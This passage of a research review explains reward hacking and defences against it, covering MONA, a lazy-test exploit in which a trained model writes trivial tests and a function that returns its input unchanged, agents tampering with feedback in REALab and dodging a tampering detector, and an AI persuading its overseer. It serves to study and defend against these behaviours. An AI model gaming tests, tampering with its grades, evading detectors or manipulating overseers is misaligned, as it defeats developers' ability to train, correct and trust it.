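| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps |

Process rewards alone produced the most correct answers but also the least valid reasoning. The model's solutions were often too long, repeated steps and contradicted themselves. By contrast, Uesato and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy reasoned better after imitating human solutions. A reward for matching individual calculations doesn't require the steps to form a coherent argument. Reasoning was much better when the final answer had even a 10% weight in the reward.

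But the evidence is weak. Palandye and colleagues trained each model only once, and the difference in valid reasoning between the process-only and outcome-only models is about 8 of 45 problems. Giving the process reward more weight also didn't consistently help. A mixture with 50% process reward reached 57.4% accuracy, but one with 10% reached only 49.3%, which is lower than with outcome rewards alone. With one run per setting, that drop could be due to chance.

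### Does grading only the outcome make learning harder?

One argument for step grading is that a single score contains too little information about a long attempt. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that this disadvantage is smaller than it seems. They assume that each of an attempt's H steps has a true reward and that the data record only the total. A learner can look for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, choosing the candidate with the smallest squared error, and then train a policy on them. For any policy, the error in its predicted total reward is at most about:

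$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of attempts in the data, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the small probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some situation and how often that pair appears in the data. If C stays the same, the amount of data needed for the same bound doesn't grow exponentially with the number of steps, but doubling the steps requires about eight times as much data.

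The theorem requires the data to cover only each option at each step, whereas earlier analyses had suggested that the data might have to cover whole attempts. If the data come from random choices between two options at each of 20 steps, each option at each step appears in half of the attempts, while a particular sequence of choices appears about once in a million. Different beginnings can lead to the same situation, and rating errors that cancel after one beginning usually won't cancel after another. This makes it hard for overrated early steps to hide underrated later ones, even though only the total is visible.

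Jia and colleagues also studied how to derive step rewards from outcomes by continuing an attempt many times from a given point. Scoring each step by the expected final reward after it can lead to a worse policy. For example, an attempt that stays at a 90% chance of success for ten steps would receive 9 points without making progress. The alternative is to score each step by its advantage, which is how much it improves on the expected result of a fixed reference policy. Steps that make no progress then receive no reward, and the best policy remains the same, much as with potential-based shaping.

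The theorem doesn't show which kind of reward is easier to exploit, because it assumes that the recorded total is the sum of the true rewards and that the true reward function is among the candidates. For both kinds of feedback, these assumptions rule out the gap between proxy and true reward that reward hacking depends on.

The theorem's coverage condition is also hard to meet with language models. When every token counts as an action, the situation includes all the text so far, so attempts that begin differently never reach the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering single actions then amounts to covering whole attempts. Training also moves the policy towards responses that the original data may not contain. If none of the recorded solutions consisted only of "Thank you.", C would be infinite for a policy that gave that response, and the theorem would not limit how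 much the fitted reward could overrate it.

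## Does short-sighted training prevent multi-step exploits?

In the few small experiments that have tested it, short-sighted training prevented multi-step exploits that ordinary reinforcement learning taught. Ordinary training can credit an early step with reward that arrives later, so an agent can learn to prepare an exploit even when every step is graded. Short-sighted training removes that credit by giving each action only its own score. It doesn't prevent exploits that fit into a single step, and it makes the agent's skill depend on how well an overseer can judge an action before seeing its results.

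### How long a delay an exploit can survive

Suppose an agent can act honestly and earn 1 point now, or begin an exploit that earns 2 points d steps later. With a discount factor of γ, the exploit is worth 2γᵈ now, so it beats honesty if:

$$2\gamma^d > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad d < \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

If γ is 0.9, the limit is about 6.6 steps, so the exploit is worthwhile with a delay of up to six steps. Its discounted value is 1.06 points after six steps and 0.96 after seven. If γ is 0, a delayed exploit is never worthwhile. The table also shows how the limit changes when the exploit earns 10 points.

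| Discount factor γ | Longest delay at which a 2-point exploit pays | Longest delay at which a 10-point exploit pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | No limit |
| 0.99 | 68 steps | 229 steps |
| 0.9 | 6 steps | 21 steps |
| 0.5 | Never (a tie after one step) | 3 steps |
| 0 | Never | Never |

Discounting gives no firm protection against multi-step exploits unless the discount factor γ is 0, because a large enough delayed reward can outweigh any other discount. Developers can instead use a fixed optimization horizon, which fully counts rewards within a set number of steps and ignores later ones.

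Both methods also affect honest work. A coding agent that reads the date module at step 3 gets no reward for it until the tests pass at step 64. At γ = 0, training would not reinforce reading anything, so the foresight has to come from another source.

### Approval in place of later reward

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method for this in January 2025. They call it MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It trains the agent to choose, in each state s, the action a with the highest value of:

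$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

The first term is the immediate reward, which is often 0 until the task is finished. The second is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. In practice, one judge can give a single score that covers both.

MONA needs little new software. Farquhar and colleagues split each rollout into one-step episodes, add the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and run the usual policy-gradient update. The overseer has to judge each action without seeing its outcome, since approval based on actual or simulated outcomes can bring the exploit back.

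Farquhar and colleagues also proved a theorem about which incentives remain. They draw the training set-up as a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it affects. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. It has this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from its action, through the quantity, to something it is trained to maximize.

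Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximize all later rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. MONA evaluates each action only by its own immediate reward and approval. The agent then has an incentive to control those two scores and the state that produces them, but nothing further ahead. It therefore gains nothing by setting up a high score for a later step.

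The theorem leaves the agent with a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a different way of collecting feedback to address this problem.

Farquhar and colleagues call approval a kind of reward shaping, but Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem about harmless bonuses doesn't cover it, because those bonuses cancel only if the learner adds them up over time. Suppose a designer gives the bicycle 3 points for every move right and takes away 3 for every move left, but the goal is on the left. A far-sighted agent still learns to reach the goal, because any points it gains on a detour to the right are lost on the way back. A short-sighted agent compares +3 with −3 at each position and rides right, away from the goal.

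The policy a MONA agent learns therefore depends on the overseer's foresight. If the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect, MONA learns that policy. If it equals the future reward that a human expert would collect, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues use this second result to argue that MONA can improve on imitation.

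Both results measure success by the reward used in training. If that reward has a loophole, the highest-scoring policy may be one that exploits it, and an overseer who predicted the reward perfectly would approve every step of the exploit. Short-sighted training therefore protects against multi-step exploits only if the overseer predicts what the developers want rather than what the agent will score.

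### Writing tests and then passing them

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a two-step version of the lazy-test exploit. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, first wrote ten tests for a short Python problem. It then wrote a function to solve the problem, with its own tests in view. Training used 649 problems and evaluation used 500. Each problem also had 10 to 20 reliable tests that didn't affect the training reward.

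A separate, fixed copy of the model graded the tests. A test earned 1 point if it had a valid input and the correct expected output, 0.3 if it had only one of these, and 0 if it had neither. The function's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, and the average test grade counted for a tenth as much. The function also lost 0.002 points per character, which came to between 0.2 and 1 point for a typical answer.

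Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues left room for training to improve its performance by telling it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They believe the prompt also affected exploration in subtle ways.

Both methods used the same scores, but only ordinary reinforcement learning credited the tests with the score of the function that followed. Suppose, for example, that the grader gives broad tests 0.9 and trivial tests 0.7, and the length penalty is the same for both functions.

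| Tests | Score for the tests, at one-tenth weight | Score for the function | Credit for the tests under ordinary reinforcement learning | Credit for the tests under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.07 |

The grader prefers the broad tests in both cases, but under ordinary reinforcement learning the function's score outweighs that preference.

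Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA. The models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward, but their functions did worse on the reliable tests. After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of model were writing better code, but the tests they wrote had begun to differ. For one problem, the models had to write a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word in a text. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tested it only on single words and an empty text, while the MONA model also tried whole sentences and single letters.

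By about step 500, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned the exploit. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a function that returned its input unchanged. That function was eight characters shorter than one that sorted the list, which also reduced the length penalty by 0.016 points. Later, the model usually repeated one test and returned a constant. The MONA model wrote a function that sorted the list.

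Models trained with either method tried the exploit during training, so MONA worked by not reinforcing it.

It is less clear why MONA favored broad tests. A trivial test with the right answer is still correct, so a grader that checked only correctness should give it full marks. In *43*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) raised this with David Lindner, who helped develop MONA. Lindner thinks the grader also somewhat favored broader tests, although its instructions concerned correctness. Its prompt described the final score as a measure of the tests' "overall quality and effectiveness", which may have contributed.

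The researchers did not run the experiment with a grader that checked only correctness. Such a grader would reward trivial and non-trivial tests equally, so the outcome would depend on which kind the model tended to write at first. Lindner expected that MONA would still have avoided the exploit, because the model didn't tend to write trivial tests at the start. Filan was less sure, since trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write.

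But the grader's slight preference for honest work can't explain the difference between the two methods, because both used the same grader. That preference was enough to prevent the exploit only under MONA, where later reward could not outweigh it.

In a second experiment, on loan decisions, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to use information it was supposed to ignore, and MONA did not. A third experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary reinforcement learning produced no exploit for MONA to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues expected it to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but always went back to competing, as they did under MONA.

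### A longer horizon and a worse overseer

Episodes in the test-writing experiment had only two steps. To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a simulated four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The developers want only one box in the hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

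An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the total step penalty cannot exceed 0.5 points. The second box earns a full point, so the exploit always earns more than the intended behaviour for an agent that counts reward over the whole episode.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated what the agent would do with different optimization horizons. To set the approval, they found the best policy under a corrected reward, which subtracts a point for every box after the first. Then they scored each action by how well this policy could do afterwards. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box, as intended. As the horizon grew, it became more likely to block the camera.

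A further experiment added random noise to the approval to imitate a less reliable overseer. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for good performance and short enough to avoid the exploit.

That range depends on how complicated the exploit is. In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could safely be. Developers who don't know about an exploit can't measure its length, so Farquhar and colleagues advise a cautious estimate.

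In another experiment, the agent received no approval. It needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it avoided the exploit better than an agent with very noisy approval, plausibly because random errors in approval sometimes reward a step towards the exploit.

Short-sighted training does not always prevent multi-step exploits. If the first step of an exploit earns a high score by itself, a short-sighted agent can take it by accident and then find the remaining steps within its horizon. A longer horizon can also lower the total reward. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead chooses a path with a better second step and ends with −91.

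When the horizon is several steps long, rewards beyond it can also influence an action indirectly. Suppose each action gets credit for five steps of reward. The action at step 1 gets no credit for a reward at step 9, but the action at step 5 does, so training changes what the agent does at step 5. That can change the reward at step 5, which counts towards the first action. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect influence to be less harmful than crediting each action with rewards from the whole episode, but they can't predict its effects.

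### Unlearning the exploit

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether short-sighted training works only by keeping the policy from sampling the exploit often. They used PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, to train a neural network in Camera Dropbox, starting from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA replaced this behaviour with the intended one in about as many steps as it needed to teach the intended behaviour from scratch, and all three runs gave similar results. Because the policy sampled the exploit constantly at first, MONA must have changed which actions training rewarded.

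The approval in these runs came from a policy that already knew how to do the task properly. Real developers would need an overseer that works this out for itself. Heath (2026) made a first attempt to build one in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In March 2026, Heath also checked the data the original team had released for its PPO experiments.

| Training | Exploit | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
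| Ordinary reinforcement learning, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval, released data | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer, Heath's run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm what the released data contain, but they do not come from a new full-length run of the experiment. For the last row, which is new, Heath trained two simple classifiers on recorded actions, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict the exploit, and used the difference between their predictions as approval.

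That agent never used the exploit, but it also rarely did the task. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and no run with a learned overseer lasted longer than 3,072 steps. The agent had barely learned to push boxes, so it had had little chance to learn to block the camera. Heath acknowledges this and notes that longer training might produce competent behaviour or bring the exploit back. Most settings also had only one run. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a learned overseer is safe.

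### What the overseer can't foresee

Some good plans look bad at the start. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have been very unlikely to teach this move, because an overseer would have had no reason to approve of it. MONA should also earn less training reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, since it doesn't maximize total reward across steps.

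Go has a perfectly specified reward, so the strange move was safe to reinforce. When the reward may be wrong, an overseer can't easily tell a brilliant move from the first step of an exploit, and MONA gives up the brilliant moves along with the exploits. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring. They would use MONA where even rare disguised failures are unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitors to catch them all.

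How much performance the agent loses depends on how the overseer predicts whether an action will be useful. The overseer could approve only actions that would help if it finished the task itself. This is very safe, but the agent can't learn any plan that the overseer couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues usually prefer an overseer that predicts how useful an action will be if the agent continues, because people can often recognize a good plan that they couldn't have made.

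Letting someone more capable make the prediction allows still more plans, but the overseer might now reward an exploit without knowing it exists. Suppose traders in a prediction market bet on the coding agent's final score. After seeing ten lazy tests, they might correctly expect a perfect score and push the price up. An overseer who used the price as approval would then reward the exploit.

Short-sighted training doesn't prevent exploits that need only one step. In the test-writing experiment, the model sometimes wrote good tests and then a function that listed the right output for each of them. Lindner told Filan that this happened more often under ordinary reinforcement learning, but that MONA isn't designed to stop it. The researchers prevented it with the penalty on long code, since a separate line for every test makes the code longer. They had to know about the exploit to choose this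 remedy, and MONA is meant to make such patching unnecessary for longer exploits.

Developers also have to decide how much the agent may do in one step. If one message can hold both the tests and the function, MONA doesn't prevent the lazy-test exploit. If the agent submits one line at a time, an overseer has to guess how useful each line will be. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately, as long as the agent couldn't do unacceptable harm within it. For a very capable system, that step might be short.

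Lindner supports short steps, arguing that the agent has fewer ways to deceive an overseer in one step than in ten. A long series of steps can also lead to situations that people no longer understand, where they may trust the score more than their own judgement.

### A policy that plans anyway

Short-sighted training limits which rewards count towards an action, but not what the policy computes before acting. Language models, for example, learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who argued against short-sighted training in 2020, on the risk that a policy learns to plan by itself. Such a policy could pursue an exploit that its training never rewarded.

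Approval may even encourage this planning. If an overseer scores actions by their expected long-term results, a policy that can also predict those results will score better. The same actions could also have come from far-sighted training. For any approval function M, there is an ordinary reward R for which M is exactly the best achievable return:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

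Suppose broad tests have an approval of 0.9, the best action after them has an approval of 0.8, and γ is 1. R for the tests is then 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, and adding the 0.8 of future reward brings the total back to 0.9. A far-sighted agent trained on R would therefore prefer the same actions as a short-sighted agent trained on M.

Defenders of approval can accept this equivalence and still prefer approval, because people make different mistakes with the two kinds of feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reinforce every action that led to one overrated result at the end of an episode, whereas under MONA each action has to win approval separately. The equivalence also assumes that the agent can't influence the feedback. If the agent can raise its own score at step 50, ordinary reinforcement learning, unlike MONA, rewards the 49 steps of preparation.

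Filan raised another of Ngo's arguments with Lindner, that an overseer's predictions can be manipulated. In the example, an AI system writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines how the book will continue. The imagined book turns into propaganda for AI, but the overseer approves of the opening because they find the book persuasive or expect it to sell well. The system has then earned approval for starting a harmful plan without any reward from later steps.

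The control-incentive theorem doesn't rule out multi-step exploits. Lindner's general defence of MONA is that the first step of an exploit would have to look at least as good to the overseer as honest work. A superhuman system might manage this, but Lindner expects most exploits that a policy stumbles on to look odd and score lower.

This defence weakens as the overseer needs to foresee more. An overseer who predicts the book only roughly won't be persuaded by propaganda, but also can't reward an opening that prepares a subtle ending. Rewarding such an opening requires a detailed prediction, which may persuade the overseer too. In Camera Dropbox, rough predictions were good enough to teach the task without the exploit, but their errors were random, whereas a persuasive plan would push them all in the same direction.

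In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that reach beyond the training episode. The argument includes training on short episodes designed to encourage long-term planning. MONA's approval is meant to produce actions that are useful in the long run, so the argument may apply to MONA as well.

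### When selection looks further ahead than training

Even if each update is short-sighted, developers may reintroduce long-term incentives by choosing among trained models. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a simple game in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
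|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point, so it increases the total discounted reward only if γ is above 0.5. An agent trained with γ = 0 should always defect. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it would show that a supposedly short-sighted agent had learned to give up immediate reward for more reward later.

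Agents trained in the ordinary way with γ = 0 almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of agents from the highest-scoring fifth. Each agent still learned with γ = 0, but many populations now learned to cooperate.

This happens because an agent that cooperates often by chance also benefits from its own earlier cooperation, so it has a high score when the procedure selects which agents to copy. Cooperation was more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of copying. Similarly, more rollouts help training find a rare exploit, and more updates help the exploit spread.

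Some populations learned to cooperate even when selection took place after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its latest reward already includes the benefit of having done so.

The same correlation can mislead a single agent. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, with γ = 0 and no selection. In 10 of 30 runs from a specially chosen starting point, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. It usually repeated its previous move, so cooperation mostly earned 0 and defection mostly earned −0.5. The agent rarely encountered the cases in which defection earns a higher reward. Without that starting point, it always learned to defect.

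As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the agents between copies of the game after every step. The next agent then benefited from any cooperation, so cooperating no longer improved an agent's own chances of selection. This brought cooperation close to its normal level in most cases, although small populations with selection after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy didn't work in a more realistic simulation, in which a system recommended news articles and learned to predict what users would click on. The recommendations changed users' interests and which users stayed. With population-based training, predictions improved faster, but users changed faster too. Selection favoured systems whose users had become easier to predict, although no system had learned to look ahead. Moving the systems between groups of users didn't noticeably reduce this effect. Krueger and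 colleagues think the remedy is unsuitable here because the groups become increasingly different, so what works for one may not work for another.

Language model developers also apply selection when they train several versions and keep the best. Suppose they train 20 coding agents with MONA and keep the one whose functions pass the largest share of its own tests. Lazy tests raise that share, so the choice favours an agent that writes them, even though no update rewarded it for doing so. One choice among 20 exerts much less selection pressure than repeated copying, and developers can avoid the problem by comparing the agents on reliable tests that the agents did not write.

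## Can grading an action the agent did not take protect the feedback?

Grading an action the agent did not take, a method called decoupled approval, can protect the feedback if tampering shifts every grade by the same amount. It protects only partially if tampering raises its own grade more than the grades of other actions, and it does not protect against an exploit that the overseer sincerely approves of. The method worked well in a simulated 3D world, but there appears to be no published test of it on a language model.

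Short-sighted training can't fully protect the feedback, because an action can corrupt its own grade. Suppose a reviewer grades each of the coding agent's commands, and the training software reads the grades from a file that the agent can edit. The reviewer gives an honest edit 1 point and tampering with the file 0. But tampering adds 10 to the next grade the software reads, so the agent receives 10 points for it. The extra points arrive in the same step as the action, so even a fully short-sighted agent learns to tamper.

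### A false reward that nothing contradicts

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. An ordinary agent learns the reward of a situation only by being in it, so the robot never gets a reading about the shower from a working sensor.

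No method can solve this problem without some assumption about the corruption. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues pair each possible world with a mirror world, where a true reward of r becomes 1 − r but the corruption keeps the observed rewards the same. An agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at each step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. If every kind of corruption is possible, the worst-case loss of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

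Feedback about other situations can help if corruption is limited. Suppose there are two rooms, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts readings. An agent that can only read the reward of the room it is in gets 0 in room A and 1 in room B. The readings may be right, but the true rewards could also both be 0 (if B is corrupt) or both be 1 (if A is). If the agent can instead ask about both rooms from either one, and gets the same two answers in each, the answers must be right, because otherwise both rooms would be corrupt.

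In what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled reinforcement learning, an agent can ask about the reward of one situation while it is in another. If at most q situations corrupt readings, the agent can learn a situation's true reward by majority vote when it can ask from more than 2q situations. It can also learn the true reward by asking from a single situation that the designers know to be safe.

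### One action to execute and another to grade

In decoupled approval, the agent gets feedback on an action other than the one it takes in the current situation. The method builds on approval-directed agents, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent chooses the action it expects a human overseer to rate most highly after careful thought. The overseer can rate an action the agent hasn't taken, so the rating doesn't have to come after the action. In a later version, the agent usually acts, but occasionally it instead sends a person a description of its intended action to score.

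If a person graded every action before the agent executed it, no action could corrupt its own grade. But the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. In 2020, Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval as a way to get a similar benefit without the wait. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy draws an action to execute, a. It then independently draws a second action, k, called the query, using the same probabilities.
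2. The agent executes a, which may tamper with the feedback.
3. The overseer grades k as a choice in the original situation. The training software reads this grade, along with any corruption that a has caused.
4. The update makes k more or less likely according to the observed grade. It gives a no credit or blame.

A coding agent trained this way would generate two possible next commands, run one, and receive a grade on the other. As in MONA, the agent is trained to maximize only the immediate grade, and that grade covers the command's long-term effects.

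Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, describe the general setting as a corrupt feedback Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, with states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving between states. The corrupt version adds queries and a corruption function, c. If the overseer's true grade for query k in state s is δ(s, k), the agent observes:

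$$\tilde d = c(s', k, \delta(s,k))$$

The executed action can affect the grade through s′, the state that follows it. Standard reinforcement learning assumes the observed grade always equals the true one.

### Why the extra points cancel

The table shows every combination of executed and graded action in the tampering example.

| Executed action | Graded action | True approval | Observed grade |
|---|---|---|---|
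| Honest | Honest | 1 | 1 |
| Honest | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Honest | 1 | 11 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 0 | 10 |

Ordinary approval training always grades the executed action, so only the first and last rows occur, and tampering scores 9 points more than honest work. With decoupled approval, all four rows occur. If the policy tampers with probability p, a query about honest work receives 1 + 10p on average and a query about tampering receives 10p. Honest work therefore scores 1 point more for any p, which matches its lead in true approval.

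The general proof assumes that corruption adds an amount that may depend on the new state but not on the query, so the observed grade is δ(s, k) + c(s′), where c(s′) is the amount added. The expected policy-gradient update is then:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c(s'))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c(s')]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

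The last term splits into two factors because the policy draws a and k independently, and only a affects the corruption. The second factor is always 0 because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so any change that makes some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total. The expected update is therefore the same as it would be without tampering.

The cancellation holds only on average. If the policy tampers 20% of the time, then in 4% of steps the agent tampers and the overseer also grades tampering, which receives 10 points. In another 16% of steps, the agent tampers while the overseer grades honest work, which receives 11 points. These effects balance over many steps, but larger corruptions make individual updates noisier, so training needs more data to average out the noise.

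Independent sampling also isn't enough for every algorithm. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's value, which can mix grades from periods when the policy behaved differently, such as 100 steps in which it tampers 90% of the time followed by 100 in which it tampers 10% of the time.

| Period | Average grade for honest work | Average grade for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 steps | 10 (10 queries) | 9 (90 queries) |
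| Next 100 steps | 2 (90 queries) | 1 (10 queries) |
| All 200 steps | 2.8 | 8.2 |

Honest work scores higher in each period but much lower overall, because most queries about tampering came when tampering was inflating all the grades. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making larger updates for actions that the policy was unlikely to query. They tested the correction on the same example, with approvals of 1 and 0 and a corruption of 10, in 100 runs with random initial estimates. The agent favoured the honest action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs with the correction, compared with 15% without it and none with ordinary approval.

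Another experiment used 1,000 small, randomly generated environments, each with ten states and four actions. Decoupled policy gradients achieved more than 80% of the overseer's own return in all of them, while ordinary approval did so in only 35%. The environments satisfied the theorem's assumption about corruption, so the experiment tested whether the method works when the theorem applies.

### Grades stored in movable blocks

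Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a platform where an agent can physically tamper with its feedback. The agent moves through a 3D world collecting apples, and the world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks. The agent can change that feedback by pushing, carrying or throwing the blocks. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other also corrupts every later reading.

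Uesato and colleagues' main experiment used a task called Unlock Door. Small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple is worth 10. The large apple is behind a door that opens only when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting it ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

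The approval came from a neural network rather than from people. Uesato and colleagues first trained a reference agent that received the true rewards through a secure channel. They then trained the other agents using approval computed as the reference agent's estimate of an action's value minus its average estimate for all available actions. This simulated overseer was competent at the task but was not set up to detect or punish tampering.

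| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reference agent with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The reference agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate indicates how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate.

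Most of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling was added. Tampering fell from 78% to 26% when Q-learning used approval and a one-step horizon instead of ordinary rewards and a long horizon. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the short horizon, because the approval also came from a network already trained on the task. But the agents' behaviour suggests that the short horizon mattered. The standard agent went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The approval agent without decoupling collected apples and tampered only when its route brought it close to a block.

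Decoupling lowered the rate of this opportunistic tampering from 26% to 12% with Q-learning and from 18% to 6% with policy gradients, while the approval and the horizon stayed the same. For Q-learning, independent sampling alone reduced tampering to 19%, and the correction for rarely queried actions accounted for the rest of the drop. Decoupling also improved the Q-learning agent's return, but the 0.3-point gain with policy gradients is too small to distinguish from chance.

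Each result averages just two training runs, evaluated over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates differed by less than 3% between runs for most agents, though the rate for standard reinforcement learning varied by 20% across three runs. The rates also depend on the layout of the world. Kumar and colleagues report that they adjusted the distance between the blocks and the apples because agents didn't explore enough to discover tampering when the two were too far apart. The 78% rate therefore doesn't indicate how common tampering would be elsewhere.

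### Can the overseer just punish tampering?

Uesato and colleagues also trained a neural network to detect tampering. The detector lowered the agent's reward and ended the episode whenever it judged tampering more likely than not. It caught every tampering episode by a standard agent that it hadn't seen during its training. But an agent trained against the detector learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes and escaped the detector in 46%.

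Punishing tampering worked better in a second task, Seek-Avoid, in which the agent collects some objects and avoids others. The simulated overseer, with access to both the true and the observed rewards, had learned to disapprove of tampering. Agents tampered in 68% of episodes under standard reinforcement learning but in only 1% under ordinary approval, which left little tampering for decoupling to prevent. When the overseer ignored tampering, agents trained on its approval often tampered.

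Decoupled approval is therefore most useful when the overseer can't reliably recognize tampering. It doesn't discourage tampering that the overseer regards as harmless, but it stops the corrupted grade from giving the agent an incentive to tamper. Uesato and colleagues suggest combining decoupled approval with a detector, which could discourage the tampering it detects.

### When tampering raises only its own grade

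The proof fails if an action changes the grade for one query more than for another. Suppose the coding agent persuades its reviewer that editing the grade file is good practice. The reviewer then adds 10 points to the grade for queries about tampering and none for queries about honest work. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. They think the assumption that an action corrupts the grades for all queries equally is too strong for many real settings.

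The table compares three kinds of corruption when the policy tampers with probability p and each corruption lasts for one step.

| Effect of executed tampering | Average grade for honest work | Average grade for tampering | When decoupled training favours honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to every grade | 1 + 10p | 10p | Always |
| Replaces every grade with 10 | 1 + 9p | 10p | Whenever p is below 100% |
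| Adds 10 only to grades for tampering | 1 | 10p | When p is below 10% |

The outcome for a self-aggrandizing action depends on how common tampering already is. If the policy tampers 5% of the time, a query about tampering earns 0.5 points on average, and training makes it rarer. At 20%, the average is 2 points, and training makes it more common. Ordinary approval would give tampering 10 points however rare it was. Decoupling can therefore suppress a self-aggrandizing exploit only while it is rare. Uesato and colleagues likewise suspect that a weaker guarantee could hold if such actions are unlikely enough at every step.

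Lasting corruption lowers the threshold. A reviewer persuaded that tampering is acceptable may keep giving it high grades, even at later steps where the agent does nothing wrong. The relevant frequency is then how often the agent faces a persuaded reviewer, which may be far more often than it tampers. Persuading a reviewer once could affect the rest of the episode, or every later episode with that reviewer.

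REALab provides little evidence about this case. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that REALab doesn't fully satisfy their assumption, so their method seems to work despite some departures from it. But according to Kumar and colleagues, REALab's blocks can't represent richer forms of tampering, such as permanently raising the feedback for one action.

### An overseer has to judge what didn't happen

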